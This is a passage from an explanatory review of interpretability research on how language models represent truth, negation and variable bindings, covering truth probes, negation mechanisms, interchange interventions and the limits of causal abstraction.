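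These probes may detect a repeated word rather than Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature for whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice would be an equally good explanation of the result with explicit opinions. In either case, the probes don't detect the sentiment of the review.

Burns suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing what many people and groups believe. I think they are right, and a method that imposed more logical laws would face the same problem, since a character's beliefs can be perfectly consistent.

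Better normalization can remove some distracting features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that step 3 removes only the most prominent difference within a pair, and that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. It therefore sorts the pairs into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. If the "banana" and "shed" prompts form separate clusters, subtracting the "Yes" and "No" means within each one also removes the XOR that the probe relied on. This works only for features that show up as clusters, and an opinion that varies from question to question may not form clusters.

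### Probes that fail on "not"

Training probes on labeled statements would seem to solve the problem, since a probe for "banana" can't fit the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using small nonlinear probes on LLaMA 30B. They trained the probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested them on a withheld topic and on negated versions of statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

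| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on facts and on negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the negated facts. The probes scored near 40%, which means they were tracking something that reverses when "not" appears. Training them on other negated statements raised their accuracy to only slightly above chance.

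They also tried CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The probes reached very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. In two of three layers, the probe gave nearly every statement without "not" a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0. It was detecting the word "not", which is enough to satisfy the law perfectly. Step 3 should have masked that difference, but these probes had a hidden layer of 100 neurons and could still detect it. A linear probe would have much more difficulty using this shortcut, because after normalization its average score is the same for both groups.

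Levinstein and Herrmann then argue that neither labels nor consistency can isolate truth. On any dataset that people can label with confidence, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online", "accepted by scientists" and "commonly believed". One of their examples, "true and commonly believed", is weaker against CCS than they suggest. If a statement is true but few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe tracking this property would give probabilities that sum to 0 rather than 1, which the CCS loss penalises. "Most people believe it" is a stronger example, because it holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation whenever most people share a view on the matter.

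### A direction that reverses and one that doesn't

Marks and Tegmark studied the geometry behind these failures. For statements about cities, they compared the direction from false to true with the corresponding direction for the negated statements. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B the two directions were opposite, in later layers they were roughly perpendicular, and later still they lined up. They suggested that the model represents both truth and something like close association, and that adding "not" leaves the association unchanged.

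Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is universal*, turned this into a method. Their model of an activation is

h = μ + t·g + t·s·r

where μ is the average for the topic, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and r is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. The product t·s is the XOR of truth and negation. It equals +1 exactly when the statement without its "not" would be true, which is why it looks like association.

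An invented example with g = (1, 0), r = (0, 2) and μ = 0 reproduces the failure:

| Statement | t | s | Activation | Score with (1, 2) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained only on the statements without "not" points along g + r, which is (1, 2), and misclassifies both negated statements. A probe trained on all four statements points along g and classifies them all correctly. For negated statements alone, the direction from false to true is g − r. If g and r are perpendicular, the angle between g − r and g + r is obtuse when r is longer than g, right when they are equally long, and acute when g is longer. So we would expect the rotation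 that Marks and Tegmark saw if g, the general direction, grows from layer to layer relative to r, the reversing one.

The formula may also explain why extra training data helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. If a share q of the training statements is negated, the probe points along g + (1 − 2q)r. They added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 others, so q was about 3% and the probe kept 93% of the reversing direction, r. Their probes were nonlinear and could in principle have done better, but so few negated statements provided little training signal for this.

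Marks and Tegmark had already found that probes trained on statements and their opposites carried over better to other datasets. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which estimates the general direction separately, distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

Probability is another feature whose correlation with truth may reverse under negation. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The probability the model gave to statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but for the negated statements the correlation was −0.63. To test whether truth probes only detect probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word.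 These probes did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false, so the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

The intervention results don't separate truth from probability as well. Adding the direction for probable text to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish words scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is full success. The truth direction trained on city statements scored 0.77, or 0.85 with their negations added to the training data. A CCS direction trained on the same cities and negations scored only 0.31. The direction for probable text probably did so well because probability and truth correlate at 0.95 for the statements about Spanish words. An intervention on negated statements, where probability and truth diverge, would have been a better test of whether the model uses truth.

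### Other models, other connectives, other tasks

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on statements without "not" and tested them on the negations, across six topics and eight models. They counted a probe as successful on a topic if it tended to score true statements higher than false ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions.

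They conclude that less capable models lack a consistent truth direction, but the experiment doesn't quite show this. In the worked example, a general direction exists, and a probe trained without negations misses it because the reversing direction is larger. The results suggest instead that the general direction becomes more prominent, relative to the reversing one, as models become more capable.

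Bao and colleagues also compared the trained Llama-3.1-8B with a copy that had random weights, using statements that assign an animal to a class. Probes on the trained model separated true from false statements perfectly, while probes on the random copy scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A similar comparison had given a less clear result for sentiment, probably because single words can reveal sentiment, while truth here depends on which animal is paired with which class.

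Again with Llama-3.1-8B, they trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. All probes scored above 0.5 on both connectives, and did better on "and" than on "or" for three topics.

This is a very easy test to pass. Suppose the activation contains only the number of true parts and ignores the connective:

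| Parts that are true | Score | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | true | true |
| One | 1 | false | true |
| Neither | 0 | false | false |

Every true "and" sentence scores higher than every false one, and the same holds for "or", so AUROC is 1 for both. The test sentences come from the datasets of Bürger and colleagues. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) says that half the combined statements in these datasets are true, and that the truth of one part doesn't depend on the truth of the other. If both parts of an "and" sentence are equally likely to be true, each must be true about 71% of the time (0.71² ≈ 0.5). A probe that reads only the first part then still has an AUROC of 0.79. Showing that a model represents what "and" and "or" mean would require mixing the two kinds of sentence and applying a single threshold. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" should then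 fall below the threshold, and the same sentence with "or" above it.

Results on transfer to other tasks conflict. Bao and colleagues report that probes trained on single statements generalise well to question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained to predict whether a model's own answer is correct fail to transfer between tasks. These two kinds of probe may not detect the same thing. A probe on a statement such as "Paris is in Spain" measures how the model processes a claim it is given, while a probe on the model's own answers may detect confidence or the difficulty of the question.

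In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer that learns to represent truth by predicting text. In its training data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so a model that can tell them apart predicts the next statement better. The network first memorised individual facts in a few steps, and only much later separated true from false along a line. They found a similar pattern in existing language models. If this is how truth directions arise, they may partly track whether a text comes from a reliable kind of source.

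### How a network computes "not"

Truth probes show the result of processing a negation but not how the network computes it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) traces that computation using 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

Simple addition can't handle negation. Suppose a model has to choose between "gas" and "solid", inserting "not" adds the same vector whatever word follows, and the model computes its answer with a weighted sum. Then "not" always changes the preference for "solid" over "gas" by the same amount. But "not" has to raise that preference in "a substance that is not a gas" and lower it in "a substance that is not a solid". As with XOR, a nonlinear step has to combine "not" with the word it negates.

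Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a network could process "an animal that is not an amphibian". It could promote everything that fits "animal" and then suppress what fits "amphibian", or it could construct a new representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words like "mammal".

In either case, the model has to combine the information about "not" with the negated word. To see where this happens, the researchers took the activation at the last token of that word or phrase, reduced it to two dimensions with PCA, and looked for the line that best separated negated from ordinary prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the line separated the two almost perfectly by layer 4. This alone is weak evidence about the effect of training, since "not" should be readable in a random network too.

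Stronger evidence comes from switching off attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into a token's activation. When the researchers switched it off at the end of the prompt around layer 14, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. They then translated attention's output there into the words it makes more or less likely. It promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". A larger language model checked whether any of the ten most promoted words were related to the negated phrase, and found at least one in at least one layer for over 80% of the prompts. Among the most suppressed words, it found one related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "Europe", for over 30%.

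Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction is more important. The two percentages overstate the difference, because far more words relate to "not in Europe" than to "Europe". When the researchers examined sparse autoencoder components, the evidence also favoured construction, but they found interpretable components for only eight of about 20 prompts.

The constructed representation also isn't quite logical negation. In logic, "not gas" covers everything that isn't a gas, but the network moves from "not gas" to a typical alternative, such as "liquid". This suits next-word prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that a second "not" would lead back to "gas", as the law of double negation requires.

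A model may compute negation but not act on it. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right word on 95.2% of ordinary prompts but only 50.5% of negated ones. For example, it completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet adding "not" shifted its preference towards the right answer in 97.4% of pairs. The researchers traced the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words that often occur with the negated one. Switching off attention from a well-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%.

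Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found the same gap when asking models whether negated statements were true. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. Probes decoded the truth of the statements with accuracy at or near 100% in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed those answers. By the middle layers, it had changed the activations after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, but not those of the statement itself. A truth direction can therefore pass the decoding and negation tests even if the model doesn't use it to answer.

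### Impossible and paradoxical statements

The law of negation doesn't distinguish sentences that happen to be false from sentences that can't be true. "Paris is in Spain" could have been true, while "The object is entirely red and not red" could not, but both are false and both have true negations.

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Yoon Pyo Lee (2026) looked for signs of impossibility in the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The 85 test statements formed 17 groups, each containing a contradiction, paradox or philosophical puzzle, three rewordings of it and a coherent counterpart. For example, "A plane figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle" was paired with "A square is drawn inside a circle". Lee tested probes only on groups left entirely out of their training data. At layer 18, probes separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy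 of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. Classifiers given only the words or the length of the statement reached at most 0.54.

The model's own labels were much cruder. It called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. PCA was misleading here too. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance but measured almost nothing except the length of the activation vectors.

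Lee doesn't claim to have found a concept of impossibility. Every coherent statement in the set was also a control, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between the controls and the rest. The labels mark coherence, not truth, so a good score doesn't show that impossibility and ordinary falsehood have separate directions. Testing that would require statements that are false but coherent, like "Paris is in Spain". A probe for impossibility should class these with the coherent statements, and a probe for falsehood should not.

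Paradoxes also violate the assumption behind CCS. Burns and colleagues note that the second term of the loss expresses the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. "This sentence is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true, so "yes" and "no" are equally good answers to whether it is true. If their probabilities must be equal and sum to one, both are 0.5, which the second term penalises.

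In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma uses a similar argument, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, against truth probes in general. Suppose the probe is given the sentence "This probe classifies this sentence as false". If the probe does so, the sentence is true and the probe is wrong. If it doesn't, the sentence is false and the probe is wrong again. So no probe can be right about every sentence, though one could still be right about sentences on cities and Spanish words.

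### How far logical laws narrow the candidates

The four questions in the "banana" table give eight statements, which can be labelled true or false in 2⁸ = 256 ways. If a statement and its negation must get opposite labels, 2⁴ = 16 ways remain, including the correct labelling, its exact reverse, and the "banana" labelling. The law of negation rules out the other 240 but gives no basis for choosing among these 16.

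Adding "and" helps detect a probe that reverses every truth value, because such a probe would label "A and B" true whenever it labelled either part true, which is the rule for "or". Burns and colleagues therefore suggest using conjunctions to work out which side of a CCS probe means "true". But all 16 ways of labelling the four simple questions remain possible, because the rules for "not", "and" and "or" extend each one to every combination without conflict. For example, a story in which iron is a gas and Rome is not in Italy can be logically consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point about the laws of probability, which rule out some alternatives to truth but far from all of them.

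Logical laws are therefore more useful for testing a probe than for finding one. Using labels had already ruled out probes for "banana", and testing on negated statements then ruled out probes for association and for probable text, which had seemed accurate on statements without "not". Ruling out other alternatives requires factual knowledge. For instance, separating truth from common belief requires statements that most people get wrong and the researcher gets right. No such statements are available for questions that nobody can yet answer.

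## Variables: keeping track of which value belongs to which name

The program "x = 3, y = x, print y" outputs 3. No line puts y next to 3, so a reader has to go from y to x and from x to 3. In a program this short one could also guess, because 3 is the only number. With a second number, guessing fails:

| Program | Output |
|---|---|
| x = 3, z = 5, y = x, print y | 3 |
| x = 5, z = 3, y = x, print y | 5 |

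Both programs contain the same symbols, so a list of the concepts present isn't enough to determine the output. The same is true of stories: "Ann owns the violin and Ben owns the kite" and "Ann owns the kite and Ben owns the violin" mention the same people and objects, but the kite has a different owner in each.

Matching variables to their values is the binding problem again, with one added difficulty. Subject and object are roles that occur in nearly every sentence, so training can give each one a fixed vector. But the link between x and 3 exists only in this program, and the next program may link x to 7, so a network has to form the link while it reads and hold it in its activations.

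### Swapping one value between two runs

Researchers study such links by proposing an algorithm and testing whether the network's activations play the part of the algorithm's variables. The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition that amounts to

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

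Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

The usual test is the interchange intervention, which is activation patching guided by an algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the activations that supposedly hold one variable from the second run into the first. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches this prediction.

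A small network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues describe, shows how this works. It takes four bits, a, b, c and d, and answers "yes" if "a = b" and "c = d" are both true or both false. Its first layer has four neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(a − b), n₂ = ReLU(b − a), n₃ = ReLU(c − d), n₄ = ReLU(d − c)

The remaining layers output "yes" if n₁ + n₂ equals n₃ + n₄. The proposed algorithm computes whether a = b and whether c = d, then compares the two results. If this algorithm correctly describes the network, n₁ and n₂ together hold the value of "a = b".

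| Run | Input | Neurons | a = b | c = d | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | true | false | no |
| Second | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | false | true | no |
| First, with n₁ and n₂ from the second | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | false | false | yes |

The algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap, and the network also outputs "yes". Both original runs produced "no", so the swap can't have simply copied an answer from one of them.

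The swap is also evidence against a rival algorithm that compares a with c and then b with d. That algorithm gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, so we can't rule it out from the network's ordinary behaviour. But a and c differ in both runs, so if n₁ and n₂ held the value of "a = c", the swap would have left the answer as "no".

### Tags for names and values

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used swaps to study how LLaMA 30B handles prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Asked where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok". They propose that it gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds a vector for the tag to the activations of both members:

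activation at the k-th person = f(person) + b(k)
activation at the k-th country = f′(country) + b′(k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

Addition can work here because a transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, so each tag stays with its own person or country. Addition failed to bind words to positions when a whole sentence had to fit into one vector.

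Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracting it from the one at "Thailand" should swap the two countries' tags, so that Alice now lives in Bangkok. They scored the answers by the original pairing:

| Edit | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
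| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The score compares only the two countries in the prompt, so an accuracy near 0 means the model almost always ranked the other person's country higher. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, as the formula predicts. Vectors of the same length in random directions had almost no effect.

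The tags also carried over between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where chance accuracy is 0.33, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated elsewhere. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.71 with tags from questions about coloured shapes, and 0.31 with random vectors. It was only 0.47 with tags from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. The edits worked better in larger models, and one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

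### Longer lists

Since the tags follow the order of the pairs, a model could answer by remembering "the second pair" and fetching whatever is there. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on lists of up to 20 groups. They designed pairs of prompts in which different ways of finding the answer lead to different words. In this example, each prompt lists four people with the food or drink they love, then asks about one of them:

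| Prompt | 1st pair | 2nd pair | 3rd pair | 4th pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The result depends on what that activation contains:

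| Mechanism | Content of the copied activation | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | nothing relevant | tea |

Some questions require a reflexive pointer. Attention only reaches backwards, so in "Tim loves tea" the activation at "Tim" can't contain the later word "tea". The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for an activation at "Tim" that combines both words.

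In the example, "pie" is also the second prompt's answer, so the copied activation might contain the answer itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed that answer to "cod", which doesn't occur in the first prompt. The model didn't answer "cod" after the copy, but it did when they copied the activation one layer later. The earlier activation apparently held a pointer, which was useless in a prompt without "cod".

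With 20 groups, position alone controlled Gemma 2 2B's answers near the start and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from groups close to the indicated position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more there. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed a similar mixture of mechanisms.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula for how strongly the model favours group i:

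score(i) = w × (bell curve centred on the indicated position) + (bonus if i is the lexical match) + (bonus if i is the reflexive match)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's actual probabilities. A purely positional account scored 0.44, but this understates how well position predicts the probabilities, because the account puts all the probability on a single group and gets no credit for near misses. Spreading the probability equally over all 20 groups scored 0.50. A fairer comparison is a bell curve without the other mechanisms, which scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asked for. The formula predicts averages over many swaps rather than the answer to each prompt.

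Earlier experiments had supported the positional account, but mostly on lists of two or three groups, where it works well. An algorithm can therefore pass interchange interventions on short inputs and fail on longer ones. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers one subspace for the order-based mechanism and one for the lexical mechanism in the vectors that attention compares, and checks both by intervention. It tests the order subspace with questions about entities that were absent from the data used to find it.

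### Following a chain of assignments

Finding the value of y in "x = 3, y = x, print y" takes two lookups, because y is assigned another variable instead of a number. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs of 17 lines each. The first 16 lines each assign a digit or another variable to a letter, and the last asks for one variable's value. Finding that value takes one to four steps, and the assignments not used in those steps are distractors.

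The network's accuracy rose in stages:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | outputs digits, more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | favours the digits on the first two lines |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | follows the chain |

The shortcut in the middle stage works because long chains in these programs often start near the top. At that stage, the network was right on over 90% of the programs whose answer was on line 1.

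To trace the final method, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied activations from the changed program into the original one. Suppose the original program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the network has to give the value of z. If the changed program starts with b = 2, copying the right activation should make the network answer 2 instead of 8. When copying an activation has this effect, its position shows where the network holds the value at that layer.

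In the clearest cases, the value moved along the chain. It was first at the 8, then at the b in "q = b", then at the q in "z = q", and finally at the end of the program. Most of this happened in layers 6 to 9, and one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) took part in both the second and third steps. This reuse suggests that the network represents values similarly at different points in the chain.

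The network also kept its shortcut. At the end of training, when the answer was on line 1, copying a single activation at the last token, near the start of the network, still changed the answer over 80% of the time. The network had added a general method, but no one could have told from its near-perfect accuracy that it used both.

Wu and colleagues also applied standard statistical tools, reducing the activations with PCA and training sparse linear classifiers to predict the digit and the variable name. The classifiers selected 10 components for the digit and 26 for the name. Swapping only the digit components had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87.08% of the time. These tools had therefore found largely separate codes for names and values, and the network used both.

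The evidence is weaker for the longest chains. In four-step programs, the trace disappeared after the second step, although the network still answered correctly. The network may spread the value over several places after that step, which copying one activation at a time can miss. If each step takes roughly one layer, a 12-layer network also can't follow a chain of 50 assignments one step at a time, whereas an ordinary program interpreter can.

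The network also seems to track only what is needed for the answer, not the value of every variable. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports something similar for language models that read about the changing contents of boxes. The models tend to gather the relevant statements when asked a question, rather than updating a full record after each change. A probe for a box's current contents could therefore fail partway through the text even if the model later answers correctly.

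### Variables in abstract patterns

Unlike x and Ann, the variables in a pattern task have no names in the text. After "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", the sequence "hat moon" should continue with "hat", because each example has the form ABA. If the examples had the form ABB, it would continue with "moon". The words are arbitrary, so associations between them don't help predict the next word.

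Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama 3 70B, which got 95% of such problems right. They describe three steps, each carried out by a different group of attention heads:

1. In early layers, the last word of each example attends to the earlier word that matches it. What it picks up is mainly that word's place in the example, which amounts to "this is an A" or "this is a B".
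2. In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt use these labels to predict which variable comes next.
3. In later layers, heads find the word that this variable stands for in the unfinished example.

For the first two steps, they compared examples such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp", which both end in "lamp", although "lamp" is A in the first and B in the second. Copying head outputs between such prompts moved the model towards the other pattern's answer. The final word can't explain this because it was the same in both prompts. When they disabled the most important heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all heads were disabled.

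These tests used only 20 prompts each. The variables also weren't fully abstract. Representational similarity analysis showed that the head outputs were mostly grouped by variable but still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as approximate and suggest that these traces may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

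*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines what makes a network learn such variables. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, with one example per prompt. To test for a variable, they averaged the activations at the example's last word separately for many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages to a new prompt's activations. The flip rate is the share of prompts where this change makes the network give the other pattern's answer.

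| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 50 words, 2 patterns | 0% |
| 100 words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more words, 2 patterns | near 100% |

They also trained networks on data in which some words always played the same role. If "lamp" is always A and "river" is always B, the last word of an example is enough to identify the pattern, so the network doesn't need to compare words. When every word in the vocabulary had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%, although accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed near perfect. With a vocabulary of 100 words, these networks failed when the roles were reversed.

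Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than the type of network. Even a plain network without attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, so the attention heads in Llama can't be the only way to implement such a variable. In a task modelled on Feng and Steinhardt's tags, the flip rate similarly rose from 23% with five words to close to 100% with larger vocabularies.

The flip rate, however, measures only whether one fixed vector switches the pattern regardless of the words. A high rate is good evidence that the pattern has its own direction, but a network with a low rate may still have learned a rule. The networks trained on 100 words and two patterns solved new prompts while flipping only 5% of the time, perhaps because they represented the pattern differently for different words. Their flip rate rose sharply with much more training. The transformers reproduced only the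 first of the three steps in Llama, and they applied the pattern by rotating their activations instead of using the other two types of head.

### How a flexible map can fake an algorithm

The swaps described so far replaced whole activations or head outputs, or changed them along directions that came from averages, PCA and linear classifiers. Distributed alignment search instead trains a rotation of activation space to put the proposed variable into a few coordinates. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two runs and rotates back, and training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory for neural networks, cites the linear subspaces found this way as an example of features spread over many neurons.

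A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a restriction to linear maps, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The test then cannot distinguish between algorithms that solve the task.

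The four-bit task shows why. Suppose a network's activations differ for all 16 inputs, and someone wants to show that it uses the rival algorithm, which compares a with c. A suitable map needs three parts:

1. Look up which of the 16 inputs produced the activation.
2. Work out whether a = c, put the result in one coordinate, and use the other coordinates to record the input.
3. After a swap, the coordinates may contradict each other. Translate each contradictory combination into some activation from which the network gives the answer that the rival algorithm predicts.

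Every swap now succeeds, even if the network never compares a with c, because the map computes the comparison itself and then returns an activation that produces the desired output.

The first part requires that different inputs produce different activations. The small network with four neurons violates this, because it gives n₁ and n₂ the same values whether a and b are both 0 or both 1, so no map could recover "a = c" from its first layer. But Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct. The third part requires that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

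The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested networks with random weights. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order in which the names occur. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The map only had to produce activations from which the random layers happened to output the right name. On a version of the equality task with vectors instead of bits, random networks reached over 80%.

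An algorithm that starts by copying the first vector of the equality task was harder to fake in practice. It stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear map, probably because the map was too small.

### What a linear map assumes

Restricting the map to a rotation prevents most of this. If a and c are stored along separate directions, no rotation can compute "a = c" from them, just as no linear probe can compute XOR. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

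But the restriction to linear maps assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, which is often part of what the researcher wants to find out. In the equality network's third layer, linear maps did much worse than in earlier layers, while nonlinear maps were still close to perfect. The network may store the variables there in a nonlinear form, or the nonlinear map may have computed them itself, and the scores can't be used to tell which. A more flexible map is less likely to miss a variable but more likely to compute one that the network doesn't encode, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. The same trade-off arose for probes, where a large probe could memorise almost any labels.

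Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records whether a = c, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output, but it is 0 for every normal input. A run where a ≠ c has the activation (0, 0), and a run where a = c has (1, 0). Replacing the first activation's component along the direction (1, 1) with the second's gives (0.5, 0.5). The second number is no longer 0, so the output may change, which would make it look as if the network uses "a = c".

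*Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps find such combinations of causally unrelated features, and shows that some do in practice. In one task, a map that combines a rotation with a further linear step could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such a false variable doesn't prove the real one is absent, since the network might still encode it in another form.

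Geiger and colleagues connect the problem to an older one in the philosophy of mind. If a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping links their states, then almost any system implements almost any computation. Philosophers responded by restricting which mappings count. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to settle such questions is to look at generalisation and prediction, so a mapping should be judged by how well it predicts what happens in new cases.

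Sutter and colleagues' results support this. They prove that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The maps they trained worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when the sentences used names absent from training, because learning to produce "Juana" from a random network doesn't teach a map how to produce "Maria".

New names are therefore a better test than new sentences with familiar names. Comparison with random networks is as useful for trained maps as for probes. Feng and Steinhardt's tags are stronger evidence than a trained map, because each edit adds the same averaged vector whatever the names are. Tags taken from questions about coloured shapes still linked people to countries well above chance, which a lookup table of shapes and colours could not have done.

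## Entailment and valid inference

Truth belongs to a single sentence and depends on what the world is like. Entailment is a relation between sentences. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", because any situation that makes the first true also makes the second true. Validity belongs to an argument and depends only on its form, as in this example:

- All canines are cats.
- All canines are dogs.
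- Therefore, some dogs are cats.

The conclusion is absurd, but the argument is valid as long as canines exist, because if the premises were true, any canine would be both a dog and a cat. Replacing the nouns consistently with others gives another valid argument. The argument "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines" contains only true sentences but is invalid, because replacing "canines" with "birds" leaves the premises true and makes the conclusion false.

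Some entailments depend on word meanings as well as form. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal" only because of what "dog" and "animal" mean. A network could therefore have a truth direction, or the filler-role code that GPT-OSS uses for syllogisms, without representing which statements entail which others.

### Entailment in the statistics of text

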